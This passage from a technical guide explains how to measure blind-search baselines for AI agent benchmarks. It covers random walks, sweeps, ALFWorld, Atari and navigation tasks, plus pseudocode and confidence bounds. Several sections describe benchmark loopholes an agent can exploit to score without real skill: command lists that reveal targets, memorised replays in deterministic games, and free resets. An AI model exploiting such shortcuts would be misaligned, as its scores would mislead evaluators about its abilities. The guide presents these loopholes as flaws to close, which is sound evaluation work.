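A random agent on a grid usually picks one of four directions at each step. The random search formula, 1 − e^(−C), overstates this agent's score because it assumes the pieces of a path are placed independently, while each of the agent's steps starts where the last one ended. Every step after the first has a one in four chance of undoing the previous one. On an open grid, only about half of the first 100 steps land on a new cell, and the agent typically ends up about ten cells from where it began.

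Mathematicians measure this inefficiency by the cover time, the number of steps a walk takes to visit every cell. The standard setting is a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. Dembo, Peres and colleagues proved in *Cover Times for Brownian Motion and Random Walks in Two Dimensions* (2001) that the cover time of an n × n torus approaches 4n²(log n)²/π as n grows, where log is the natural logarithm. David Aldous had conjectured this in 1989.

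For n = 20, the formula gives about 4,570 steps. A sweep back and forth along the rows visits all 400 cells in 399 moves, so the random walk takes more than eleven times as long. The random walk is slower partly because the searcher has no memory of where it has been and partly because it can only move to a neighboring cell. A searcher with no memory that could jump to a random cell at every step would need about 2,630 jumps to visit every cell.

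4,570 is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes very large grids. *Limit Law for Brownian Cover Time of the Two-Dimensional Torus* (Dembo, Rosen and Zeitouni, 2026) gives a more precise result for a continuous random path that has to come within ε of every point. On a torus of area 1, √(2π × cover time) is centred near 2 log(1/ε) − ½ log log(1/ε), with random variation that doesn't shrink as ε does. At ε = 1/20, the second term lowers the estimated cover time by about 17%. Walls raise the cover time, because a walk reaches the corners of an ordinary grid less often than it reaches cells in the middle.

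An agent looking for a single goal doesn't need to visit every cell. Using the leading term of the same mathematics, a random walk on the 20 × 20 torus takes about 760 steps on average to reach a particular distant cell. A sweep takes about 200 moves on average to reach a randomly chosen one. These averages don't give the chance of success within a fixed budget, which for a random walk is easiest to estimate by simulation.

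A random walk becomes impractical if nothing keeps it near the goal. The 2001 paper also considers a walk on an infinite grid that has to visit every cell within a distance n of its start. For n = 10, the limiting formula gives a median of more than 10 trillion steps, though this is a very rough estimate at so small a distance. The number is so large because the walk keeps wandering off and takes an enormous time to return. An agent that clicks random links on the open web is in a similar position, while one confined to a small website is closer to the torus.

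Adding random agents speeds up a search less and less as their number grows. Kim and Lawley (2023) prove in *Cover Times of Many Diffusive or Subdiffusive Searchers* that when the number of independent searchers, k, is large, the time they take to cover a space is inversely proportional to the logarithm of k. Halving that time therefore means squaring the number of searchers, for example from 100 to 10,000. An earlier estimate, that k searchers cover a space k times as fast as one, breaks down at this scale. Searchers that all start from the same place spend much of their effort on the same nearby ground, as do random episodes that reset to the same starting position.

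### Uneven priors

All the area formulas assume that the target is equally likely to be anywhere. A searcher who knows where the target is more likely to be can score higher than the formulas predict, even with the same sensor and budget.

The Coast Guard document gives an example with a square of 5 × 5 units. The target has a 50% chance of being in the central 3 × 3 square and a 50% chance of being in the surrounding border. The searcher has enough effort to cover half the total area once. With a perfect sensor, spreading this effort evenly gives a 50% chance of finding the target. Covering the centre completely and using the remaining effort on the part of the border next to it raises the chance to 61%. But concentrating the same effort on only a third of the total area, all of it inside the centre, lowers the chance to 46%, because a perfect sensor gains nothing from searching the same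 place twice.

A random searcher gains less from the same knowledge. It finds the target 39% of the time if it spreads its effort evenly. The best allocation, a coverage ratio of 0.87 in the centre and 0.29 in the border, raises this to 42%.

Morse gives the general rule for dividing effort, which is always to put the next unit where it adds most to the chance of success. The gain depends on how likely the target is per unit of area and how much searching has already been done there. Suppose a region with a fifth of the area has a 40% chance of containing the target, and the rest has 60%. If a visual searcher flying parallel lanes has only enough effort to cover a fifth of the total area once, it should put all of that effort into the small region, even though the target is more likely to be somewhere else.

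When the candidates are separate and tries are reliable, the searcher tries the most likely candidates first, and its chance of success in B tries is the sum of the B largest priors.

Game designers' habits can produce priors like these. Suppose that in half of a collection of 20 × 20 levels, the goal is in one of the 76 cells next to the outer wall. If a searcher can check 76 cells, the uniform formula predicts a score of 19%. A searcher that follows the wall first scores 50%. One that works through the rows from the top scores 24%, because the top row lies along a wall.

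Like a program that clicks bright objects first, a program that starts with the wall because goals tend to be there isn't blind, so its score belongs alongside the floor as a separate baseline. An evaluator can test whether goals cluster in certain places by running sweeps in several orders chosen in advance. If goals are spread evenly, all the orders should score about the same when they check the same number of cells. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, an agent could beat the uniform prediction by knowing where designers usually put goals, without working out anything about the current level.

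## Environment settings that let blind search succeed

The floor depends on a benchmark's rules as well as the size of its search space. On the 20 × 20 grid, a sweep with a view three cells wide finds a stationary target 70% of the time in 100 steps. Each grid percentage below is a new count with one rule changed, to show how much that rule matters.

### Area, steps and field of view

A sweep needs 150 steps to cover the whole grid. With a limit of 50 steps, its success rate falls to 35%. If the limit stays at 100 but the grid grows to 40 × 40, the rate falls to 18%. The field of view matters just as much. An agent that sees only its own cell covers 25% of the grid in 100 steps, while one that sees a strip five cells wide covers all of it in 91.

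The steps needed to cover an irregular floor plan are harder to count. Nguyen (2024), in *Coverage Path Planning For Minimizing Expected Time to Search For an Object*, points out that finding the shortest route that covers a given share of an area is NP-hard, even when the area has no obstacles inside it. Evaluators therefore have to settle for the shortest sweep they can find.

Step limits for the same task can differ by a factor of 100. In object-goal navigation, a simulated robot has to find an object such as a bed or a toilet in a home it has never visited. *HyPerNav* (2025) estimates that exploring a whole home efficiently takes 500 to 3,000 steps in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. Its robot is limited to 500 steps, while some of the methods in its comparison are allowed close to 50,000. That is enough to explore a home that takes 3,000 steps 16 times over, so a high success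 rate under the longer limit shows little about how a robot chooses where to look.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, compared learned navigation with two simple rules in Gibson, another collection of scanned buildings. The robots used the same kind of object detector and map but differed in how they chose the next place to go. One rule picked a random corner of the map, and the other picked a random frontier, a boundary between explored and unexplored space. The learned policies chose a point or a corner using a map that also showed the objects seen so far. Each robot had either 500 steps or a tighter limit that grew with the distance to the target. For example, with moves of 0.25 metres and turns of 30°, a target 5 metres away gives a limit of 5 × (20 moves + 12 turns) = 160 steps.

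| How the robot chose where to go | Success, 500 steps | Success, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random corner | 83.8% | 69.5% |
| Random frontier | 79.9% | 57.2% |
| Learned policy, any point | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Learned policy, corners | 85.3% | 69.8% |

With 500 steps, the better learned policy beat the random corner rule by only 1.5 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance over 1,000 episodes. The tighter limit tripled the gap between the two simple rules, but the learned policies still did no better than random corners, which suggests they had little skill at choosing where to look. Five robotics researchers who steered the robot succeeded 98% of the time, though recognizing objects better may explain much of their lead.

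Most of the robots' failures had little to do with search. Wang and colleagues manually checked 1,000 episodes and attributed 68 of 120 failures to the object detector and only 15 to running out of steps. A better detector raised the random corner rule's score from 77.7% to 83.8%, about four times the gain from the best learned policy.

Choosing where to look seems to matter more on HM3D. In *Frontier-as-Token* (2026), success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the frontier was chosen without a vision-language model, which reads both images and text. *STRIVE* (2025), which also uses such a model, reached 79.6% on HM3D, while the random corner rule reached 47% to 52% in five HM3D scenes. These two results come from different episodes and detectors, so the gap between them is weaker evidence than the 13.9-point drop.

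An evaluator also has to check that a "frontier" baseline really is blind. In *BioVLN* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a robot searched for instruments in simulated laboratories. A frontier explorer succeeded 74% to 88% of the time, a vision-language method 19% to 63%, and a random agent 10% to 33%. The study also reports SPL, an efficiency measure that multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest route's length to the length of the robot's route. The explorer's SPL equalled its success rate on every test set, so each successful run must have followed a shortest route. A robot that didn't know where the instrument was couldn't have done that. The explorer probably had access to the target's position, so its score can't serve as a floor.

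Longer moves have the same effect as a larger budget. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), a robot follows written directions by jumping between fixed viewpoints in a building. One baseline turns to a random heading and moves forward five times. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) reports a 16.3% success rate for a similar baseline. It also replaced the jumps with short steps and let the robot bump into things. Agents that couldn't perceive depth then succeeded at most 1% of the time, no better than chance.

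### Number, placement and movement of targets

Extra targets raise blind search's success rate if finding any one of them counts as success. With three targets in the grid, the sweep finds at least one 97% of the time but all three only 34% of the time.

Placing targets near the start also helps blind search, even if the searcher doesn't know they tend to be there. The sweep always finds a target in the quarter of the grid nearest the start, but finds one in the opposite quarter 29% of the time.

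*DivScene* (2024) tested a random agent on finding objects in simulated houses within 200 steps. The agent succeeded 8.0% of the time. Its SPL was almost as high, at 7.0%, so its successful routes were nearly as short as possible. This suggests that most of the targets it found were close to where it started. A language model that received no images did about as well, succeeding 9.0% of the time.

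Predictable routes can also let agents succeed with missing information. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, the standard agent reached the goal in 20% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 17% for an agent that received no directions. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) hid every object that the directions mentioned, yet agents still succeeded more than 44% of the time on the 2017 task with fixed viewpoints.

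Removing an agent's visual input sometimes shows that the task requires vision. *Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired* (2019) trained agents to find doors along a simulated pavement. A random walk succeeded in 5.7% of episodes within 253 actions, and an agent trained without images did even worse. Every agent with images averaged above 55%.

A sweep can't build up coverage when the target moves. If the target jumps to a random cell after every step, each look has a 3 in 400 chance of finding it, regardless of where the agent has already looked. The sweep's success rate falls from 70% to 53%, the same as that of an agent that stands still. A benchmark with moving targets therefore needs an agent that stands still among its baselines.

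### A household game that a script can solve

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The room contains numbered receptacles, such as drawers and countertops. As *PACE* (2026) explains, the agent can't see what a receptacle holds until it goes there and, if necessary, opens it. The agent has 50 steps to complete the task and gets no partial credit.

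*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a script called Patrol that needs almost none of the game's text. It visits receptacles in a fixed order, opens any that are closed, and checks only whether the target is there. After finding the target, it runs a fixed list of commands for that type of task, such as take, clean and place. Patrol solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, in an average of 9.7 steps. The benchmark's hand-coded expert, which can read hidden game information, solved 90.3%. GiGPO-7B, a language model trained on the game, solved 91.8%.

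Patrol orders its search by how often each kind of object appeared in each kind of receptacle in the training games, so it isn't strictly blind. A blind version would take longer but would probably still score high, since Patrol uses less than a fifth of the step limit on average. Chen and Chen don't report results for one.

The interface also reveals the target's location. At each step, agents receive a list of the commands the game will accept, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only if the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that used only this list also solved every unseen game. When the researchers added false "take" commands at every receptacle, its success rate fell to 18.7%. GiGPO-7B still solved 74.6% of games when every observation was blank, but only 23.9% when the list also contained false commands.

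Written advice to search systematically can also raise an agent's score. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), GPT-5.4's ALFWorld success rate rose by 7.5 percentage points after it received instructions to try likely places first and then sweep every surface and container. The instructions also explained how to heat, clean and place objects, so the sweep may account for only part of the gain.

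More steps don't necessarily help an agent that searches badly. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) resumed failed ALFWorld runs for 25 steps beyond the limit, and only 3% to 4% then succeeded. A longer limit can therefore raise the blind-search baseline while hardly changing an agent's score.

### Parallel lanes and drones

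Drone studies often use flying in parallel lanes as a baseline, and the time limit determines how clearly success rates distinguish it from other planners. *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment* (2025) simulates a search for a target on city streets, where buildings block the view. The lanes run directly above the roads, which guarantees the drone will see the whole search space. In one example, a planner that takes the buildings into account found the target in 11 seconds, a planner that visits fixed viewpoints took 24, and flying the lanes took 62. All three would succeed under the study's 120-second limit, but only the first two would succeed within 30 seconds.

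*Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) separates the value of coverage from the value of information about where to look. Its drone maps hazards along a route, with some distance to spare. Using that distance to fly in lanes gave more information about the hazards than flying straight. A planner that used a map of likely hazards gathered even more with the same path budget. The lanes are the fairer baseline, because a comparison with straight flight would also attribute the benefit of the extra distance to the planner.

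### Credit on contact and the cost of a wrong try

Suppose the agent in the grid can't recognise the target but gets credit automatically on entering its cell. It can visit 101 cells, counting the starting one, so its chance of success is 25%. If it instead has to state the target's location and gets only one try, its chance drops to 0.25%.

A declaration rule has much less effect on a searcher that recognises the target on sight, because the searcher can walk over and stop. In that case, the rule mainly tests recognition. In Wang and colleagues' manual check, seven of the 120 failures came from robots that kept exploring after locating the target. *Frontier-as-Token* normally gathers evidence over several images before stopping, and letting it stop after a single image lowered its score by 4.8 percentage points.

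A random agent's logs can show whether a benchmark enforces its declaration rule. Liu and colleagues' random agent had a 5% chance of stopping at each step, so half its runs should have ended within 14 steps. Yet its successful runs lasted about 400 steps on average. Perhaps stopping in the wrong place didn't end the run, so the agent could keep declaring success until it happened to be right.

Blind search does worse as the penalty for a wrong try increases. In the ten-drawer example, an agent with a budget of eight units finds the object 80% of the time if each opening uses one unit. If a wrong opening uses two, the agent can make only four tries, and its chance falls to 40%. If the first wrong opening ends the episode, the chance is 10%. Wrong tries can also lose points. If the object is worth one point, each wrong opening loses 0.2, and the agent can open at most eight drawers, the best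 blind strategy is to open nothing and score zero. The penalty in ALFWorld is milder, because a command that the game rejects only uses up a step.

### Dead ends and free resets

A dead end is a position from which the agent can no longer succeed. If one cell in a hundred were a hidden hole that ended the episode, the sweep's success rate in the grid would fall from 70% to about 44%.

Robots can also get stuck against walls. Some simulators let a robot that hits a wall at an angle slide along it. *End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024) reports a success rate of 50.4% with sliding and 12.9% without it. Wang and colleagues gave their robots a routine that turns left and right after repeated collisions, which raised one learned policy's success rate from 81.3% to 84.4%. An evaluator should give the blind baseline the same routine, because otherwise the agent's lead may come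 from its ability to get out of corners.

A comparison can also treat dead ends differently for the agent and the baseline. *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026) compares a learned policy with 13 classical methods for covering an area of sea. The learned policy may visit each cell only once, and its run ends if it reaches a dead end. The classical methods may revisit cells, so they can always finish, but they travel farther. They would therefore have an advantage if the comparison used only success rate and a disadvantage if it used only path length.

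Resets let an agent escape dead ends and give it more steps to search. In the grid, a second attempt of 100 steps raises the sweep's success rate from 70% to 100% if the agent remembers which cells it has checked. If the target moves to a new random cell between attempts, the rate rises to 91%.

Agents also benefit from repeated attempts. In Chen and colleagues' tests on FrozenLake, a small grid game with holes in the ice, GPT-OSS-20B solved 69% of levels in one attempt and all of them at least once in eight attempts. On ALFWorld, *Reflexion* (2023) let an agent write notes on a failed trial, reset the room and try again. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, and its notes helped it search rooms thoroughly over several trials. Three years later, Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in a single trial each.

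### Determinism and the Brute

Resets are most valuable in a deterministic environment, because an agent can replay action sequences that worked before. The best-known example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games. In the original version, the games were deterministic and always began in the same state.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute that exploits this. It works as follows:

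1. The Brute builds a tree of everything it has done since the start of the game. Each branch is a sequence of actions and the screens that followed.
2. For each action it has tried, it records the reward and the next point in the tree. One try is enough, because the result will always be the same.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total reward.
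4. It replays that sequence, occasionally inserting a random action in case this leads to something better.

The Brute never has to interpret a screen. In a deterministic game, the actions alone determine which screen comes next, so the screens add no information. The Brute uses rewards to decide which sequences to keep, so it isn't strictly blind, but it doesn't learn anything that it could apply in an unfamiliar position.

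In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later tested it on five games under a different protocol, running it for 50 million frames and averaging scores over the last 100 episodes. They compared it with DQN, which learns to choose actions from the screen. They also ran both programs with "sticky actions", a rule under which the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one.

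| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost badly on Freeway. In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, so an occasional random action rarely leads to a new point. Determinism lets a searcher memorise a good action sequence, but the searcher still has to find one.

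Sticky actions cut the Brute's Asterix score by 96% and DQN's by 11%. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times has a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned. After the first unplanned repeat, the Brute is usually in a position that its tree doesn't contain, while DQN can choose its next action based on the new screen.

Before sticky actions, researchers tried varying the start of the game. Some made the agent wait for a random number of steps before playing, and others began from random points in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues found that programs like the Brute still perform well under both methods, because everything after the start remains deterministic. A wait of 0 to 30 steps gives at most 31 starting positions, and a program can memorise a good sequence for each, while in Freeway waiting makes no difference.

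Replacing some actions with random ones would also break memorised sequences, but it can penalise skilled play. In Q*bert, one random move can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful player can stop pressing the button before reaching the edge, and any repeated move will probably end before the player falls.

Researchers adopted sticky actions gradually. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made them the default in their software for training agents, but the published settings for DQN and three of its successors had left them off. On Seaquest, one of those successors, C51, led by a wide margin under the published settings, while another, IQN, led under the new defaults. The defaults also changed other rules, such as when an episode ends, so sticky actions may not be the only reason the leader changed.

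### Determinism in current agent benchmarks

Some benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026 are still deterministic. Sokoban's rules are deterministic, as are those of the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an ALFWorld task as a single room that the software generates deterministically.

The Brute would gain little from this under ALFWorld's usual rules, which allow one attempt at each unfamiliar game. Determinism helps when an agent can reset the game or run a copy of it. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. On its own, Jev solved 31% of the unseen ALFWorld games. It solved 87% when it could see what each command would lead to in a copy of the game. Commands tried in the copy did not count towards the step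 limit.

Randomness doesn't defeat every simple program, either. Chen and Chen made each of the agent's manipulations, such as taking or cleaning an object, fail with probability 0.3, leaving everything unchanged. Patrol's success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%, close to the 0.7³ = 34% expected for a task with three manipulations. When they had Patrol repeat any command for which the game returned "Nothing happens.", it solved every unseen game again, using fewer than two extra steps on average. GiGPO-7B's success rate was 87.3%. A random environment therefore needs a baseline that checks whether its actions worked, as well as one that replays a fixed script.

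### Partial reward

Partial credit raises blind search's score. With three targets in the grid, the sweep finds all of them 34% of the time, but it scores 70% on average if the score is the share of targets found.

WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial credit for a product that meets only some of the customer's requirements. Yang, Cai and colleagues report both the average score and the share of purchases that were entirely right. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with no training on the task, scored 23.1 out of 100 but got only 5.2% of purchases entirely right. The much larger Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 42.5 and got 35.9% entirely right. Its success rate was about seven times as high as the small model's, but its score was less than twice as high. Partial credit can therefore make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are. It probably does the same for blind searchers,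 though the paper doesn't test any.

A benchmark can also turn a partial score into a pass or fail. *ReSkill* (2026) uses a version of ScienceWorld, a game about carrying out experiments, that counts a task as a success if the agent scores more than 70%. The search then ends at the easiest combination of steps that passes the threshold, so the evaluator should count such combinations when estimating N.

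Rewards along the way can also break one large search into several small ones. A lock with four ten-digit wheels can take up to 10,000 tries if it gives no sign until it opens. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. A search that uses the clicks is no longer blind, but it still requires no understanding of the lock. Where a benchmark gives intermediate rewards, the evaluator should run a simple reward-following program and report its score separately from the blind-search score.

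### A table for designers

Many of the changes that lower the floor also make the task harder for a skilled agent, so designers should look for a wide gap between the floor and skilled play rather than the lowest possible floor. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the percentages are success rates for the sweep on the 20 × 20 grid.

| Setting | What raises the floor | Size of the effect | What a designer can do |
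|---|---|---|---|
| Area and steps | Smaller area, more steps | 35% with 50 steps, 70% with 100, 100% with 150 | Set the limit well below what a full sweep needs |
| Field of view | Wider view | 25% with one cell, 70% with three, 100% with five | Narrow the view or enlarge the space |
| Number of targets | Any one of several counts | 97% for any of three, 34% for all three | Require a particular target or the whole set |
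| Placement | Targets near the start | 100% in the nearest quarter, 29% in the farthest | Vary the distance and run sweeps in several orders |
| Movement | Stationary target | 70% if it stays still, 53% if it jumps at random | Run the do-nothing agent too if targets move |
| Credit | Automatic success on contact | 25% on contact, 0.25% with one declaration, if the agent can't recognise the target | Require a declaration and end the episode if it is wrong |
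| Wrong tries | No extra cost | Ten drawers: 80% at normal cost, 40% at double cost, 10% if the first error is final | Charge for errors or limit submissions |
| Dead ends | Every mistake is reversible | 70% with no holes, 44% if 1% of cells are hidden holes | Make some mistakes final, but give clues that a skilled agent can use |
| Resets | Free retries with the same layout | 70% with one attempt, 100% with two and a memory | Count all attempts in one budget |
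| Determinism | Actions always have the same result | The Brute on Asterix: 6,909 points, or 308 with sticky actions | Add sticky actions, or allow one attempt at each new layout |
| Partial reward | Points for each part | Three targets: 34% for the full set, 70% average share | Report full success as well as the average score |
| List of legal commands | The list reveals the target | Patrol reading only the list: 100%, or 18.7% with false entries | List the same commands whether or not the target is there |

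## Building and running the baseline searchers

Formulas and settings can roughly estimate the floor, but an evaluator who wants to publish a floor has to run blind searchers on the benchmark itself. The programs are short, and most of the work is giving them the same conditions as the agent and running them for enough episodes.

### Which searchers to build

Every benchmark should have a do-nothing agent and a random agent, because both are easy to write. The other searchers depend on the task.

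| Kind of task | Searchers to add |
|---|---|
| Choosing among separate candidates, such as drawers or answers | No-repeat random agent, and a program that always gives the same answer |
| Moving through an area to find something | Sweeps in several orders |
| Games, websites and simulated homes | State-graph explorer |
| Deterministic tasks with free resets | A replay program like the Brute, reported separately because it uses rewards |
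| Control tasks with numerical observations | Networks with random weights |
| Submitting files | An empty submission, a stock template and a copy of the task description |

The last row follows *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure the environment that software runs in. Its developers run three "zero-intelligence" baselines on every task before release. One copies the specification into the required files without opening the software's source code. If this baseline passes, the specification contains the answer. A fourth baseline submits stock configuration files to test whether boilerplate is enough to pass.

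A random agent's behaviour depends on how it samples actions. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes one that picks among six types of action with equal probability and, if it picks a click, then chooses a random position. If the agent instead chose uniformly from every possible action on a 64 × 64 image, it would have 4,096 clicks and five other actions to choose from, so it would do something other than click only about once in 820 steps. An evaluator should state which rule the random agent follows, and run both if it is unclear which is stronger.

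That random agent reached the goal in 40% of runs on average across 43 planning tasks, with a limit of 1,000 steps. An agent that also reaches 40% has therefore shown no planning skill, even if the tasks look difficult.

### Three searchers in pseudocode

In the programs below, `try` and `step` each use one unit of budget, and `step` returns what the agent would see. The first program searches separate candidates.

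```
NO-REPEAT RANDOM AGENT
untried = all candidates, in random order
while budget remains and untried is not empty:
    c = remove the first item from untried
    if try(c) succeeds: stop
```

If there are too many candidates to list, the program can generate them at random and skip any that it has already tried.

```
SWEEP
route = parallel lanes, one view-width apart, fixed in advance
for each move in route:
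    if no budget remains: stop
    observation = step(move)
    if the target is in observation:
        go to the target, declare it and stop
```

Furniture will block some of these moves, so the sweep needs a rule for getting past obstacles, such as following an obstacle's edge until the agent is back in the lane. The extra moves count towards the budget.

```
STATE-GRAPH EXPLORER
untried = {}     # for each state, the actions not yet tried there
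leads_to = {}    # for each state and action, the state that followed
s = identify(first observation)
while budget remains and the task is unsolved:
    if s is new: untried[s] = legal actions, in random order
    if untried[s] is not empty:
        a = remove the first item from untried[s]
    else:
        path = shortest known path from s to a state with untried actions
        if there is no such path: stop
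        a = first action on path
    t = identify(step(a))
    leads_to[s, a] = t
    s = t
```

If the rules allow resets, the explorer treats a reset as an action that leads from any state to the start. The `identify` function, which turns an observation into a state label, needs the most care. A step counter left in the image makes every state look new, and a label that is too coarse merges different states.

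The explorer tries each action once per state, which is enough only in a deterministic environment. If actions fail at random 30% of the time, an evaluator can have the explorer try each action up to five times. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Each program should first run on a toy task with a known answer. With ten drawers and eight openings, the no-repeat agent should succeed in 80% of episodes, and over 10,000 episodes chance will rarely move the measured rate more than one percentage point from that. The sweep with a view three cells wide should find the target in exactly 279 of the 400 possible positions on the 20 × 20 grid. A different count means the program has a bug or the grid's rules differ from those the evaluator assumed.

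### The agent's interface, budget and stopping rule

A baseline should act through the same interface as the agent, because small interface differences can matter more than skill. When Chen and Chen removed the list of legal commands from the ALFWorld prompt, every language model they tested failed every game. Part of the problem was spelling, as when GiGPO-7B typed "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". A script that still had the list would have beaten these models without searching any better.

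The baseline searcher also needs the same step budget as the agent. Potapov found that none of four lightweight language models beat a random walk on mazes of 5 × 4 cells or larger, and that GPT-4o Mini generally did worse than the random walk. Two stronger models did much better on one maze, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 40%, but they had twice the usual number of steps. Extra steps also help a random walk, so the stronger models' scores should be compared with those of a random walk that has the doubled budget.

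The stopping rule can make a random agent look weaker than it should. Suppose a robot has six actions, one of which declares that it has found the target and ends the episode. A random agent will end 52% of episodes this way within four steps, usually before it has moved far. An evaluator should also run a version that wanders at random and declares only when the target is in view, using the same object detector as the agent being evaluated.

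The baseline's episodes should go through the same scoring code as the agent's, since the code may give points for very little. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments in a web browser and reports a "chance floor", the score of an agent that responds at random. Most experiments award 15 points out of 100 for completion, up to 35 for accuracy and up to 50 for patterns typical of human behaviour. Each pattern earns full credit if it is statistically significant and half credit if the data only lean in the expected direction. Random data lean that way about half the time, so they should earn slightly more than a quarter of the 50 points. A random agent that completes the experiment would score about 28 before any points for accuracy are added.

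Evaluators also need a rule for episodes that crash. *FDE-Bench* leaves out episodes that failed because of the testing software or the connection to the model, and it rejects an agent's whole evaluation if these exceed 10% of its episodes. The same rule should apply to the baseline. If 10 of 100 episodes crash and the agent succeeds in 45 of the rest, its score is 50% when crashes are left out and 45% when they count as failures. Using one method for the agent and the other for the baseline would make their scores differ by five points even if both had these same results.

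### What a fair baseline may know

A blind searcher may use everything in the rules that the agent receives, such as the legal actions, the step limit and the size of the map. It may not use the target's location, hidden variables or statistics about where targets tend to be.

A script that uses statistics from training tasks is a useful but different baseline. Chen and Chen's ALFWorld script, Patrol, uses them to order its search. Its results show how far an agent could get with those statistics and a fixed routine, which is a fair comparison for agents trained on the same games. The statistics don't always help. In one game, Patrol ran out of steps because it ranked the dining table, where the ladle was, behind 27 cabinets. A report that includes such a script should list each fact built into it and the source of that fact.

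Recognition is harder to classify. A sweep needs a way to tell whether it has found the target, and a better detector will raise its score without improving its search. If the sweep uses the agent's own detector, the two differ mainly in where they choose to look. If the benchmark is also meant to test recognition, the evaluator can add a second sweep with a crude detector.

Programs that use hidden information can still help check the benchmark. *FDE-Bench* replayed its own reference solutions and solved all 136 tasks, which confirmed that every task was solvable. But hidden information doesn't guarantee a high score. ALFWorld's built-in expert uses it and solves 83.6% of the games set in rooms from the training data, while Patrol solves 98.6% of them.

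### Bounding a rare success

A designer may want to show that a random agent almost never wins. Suppose it wins none of n independent episodes. If its true chance of winning an episode is p, the probability of seeing no wins is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Zero wins in 300 episodes therefore rules out a success rate above 1% at this confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the threshold for levels in ARC-AGI-3, takes about 30,000 episodes without a win. Running 10,000 episodes is not enough, because an agent with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of winning none.

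A single win doesn't mean that the level has failed, but it does mean that more episodes are needed.

| Wins | 95% upper bound | Episodes needed to certify a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 78,000 |

The designer should fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every win will eventually get 30,000 episodes in a row without a win, even if the true win rate is too high.

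The bound also depends on whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided. For agents that won none of 140 games, the one-sided 3/n limit is 2.1%, while *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives 2.7%, the top of a wider two-sided interval. Either is acceptable if the report specifies which one it uses.

Only independent episodes count toward the sample size, n. Running a deterministic sweep 30,000 times on the same deterministic level gives only one independent result. A random agent has the same problem if it reuses its random seeds, the numbers that determine its sequence of choices. With 30 seeds run 1,000 times each on a deterministic level, n is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

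Pooling results across levels can hide an easy level. If a random agent plays 300 episodes on each of 100 levels and never wins, its average win rate over the 30,000 episodes is below 1 in 10,000, but its win rate on any particular level is only known to be below 1%. An agent that wins one level 1% of the time and never wins the others has an average win rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

### Episodes and steps

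An episode may contain many attempts, so a success rate means little without the number of steps per episode. In the seven-move game with four actions per move, a random agent wins one attempt in 16,384, below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. But if the game restarts after each failed attempt and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent gets 142 full attempts and wins about 0.9% of episodes, 86 times the threshold.

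In this case, a million steps makes only 1,000 episodes. With no wins, the upper bound on the win rate would be 0.3% per episode. Reports should give the number of episodes, the step limit and the number of resets allowed within an episode.

Ordinary comparisons also need enough episodes. In one of Wang's environments, where the agent has to discover hidden rules about rooms and devices, a random agent won 7.7% of 1,000 episodes. A small language model trained by trial and error won 10.7% of 140 episodes. A random agent playing 140 episodes would win at least that many about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the training taught the model anything.

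### Random weight guessing

Random actions make a poor baseline for many control tasks because successive pushes tend to cancel out. A neural network with random weights behaves more consistently, since it gives the same response whenever it receives the same observation. Oller and colleagues used such networks to measure how hard a task is without training anything. Their procedure has four steps:

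1. Choose a simple network design. They used three, with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each.
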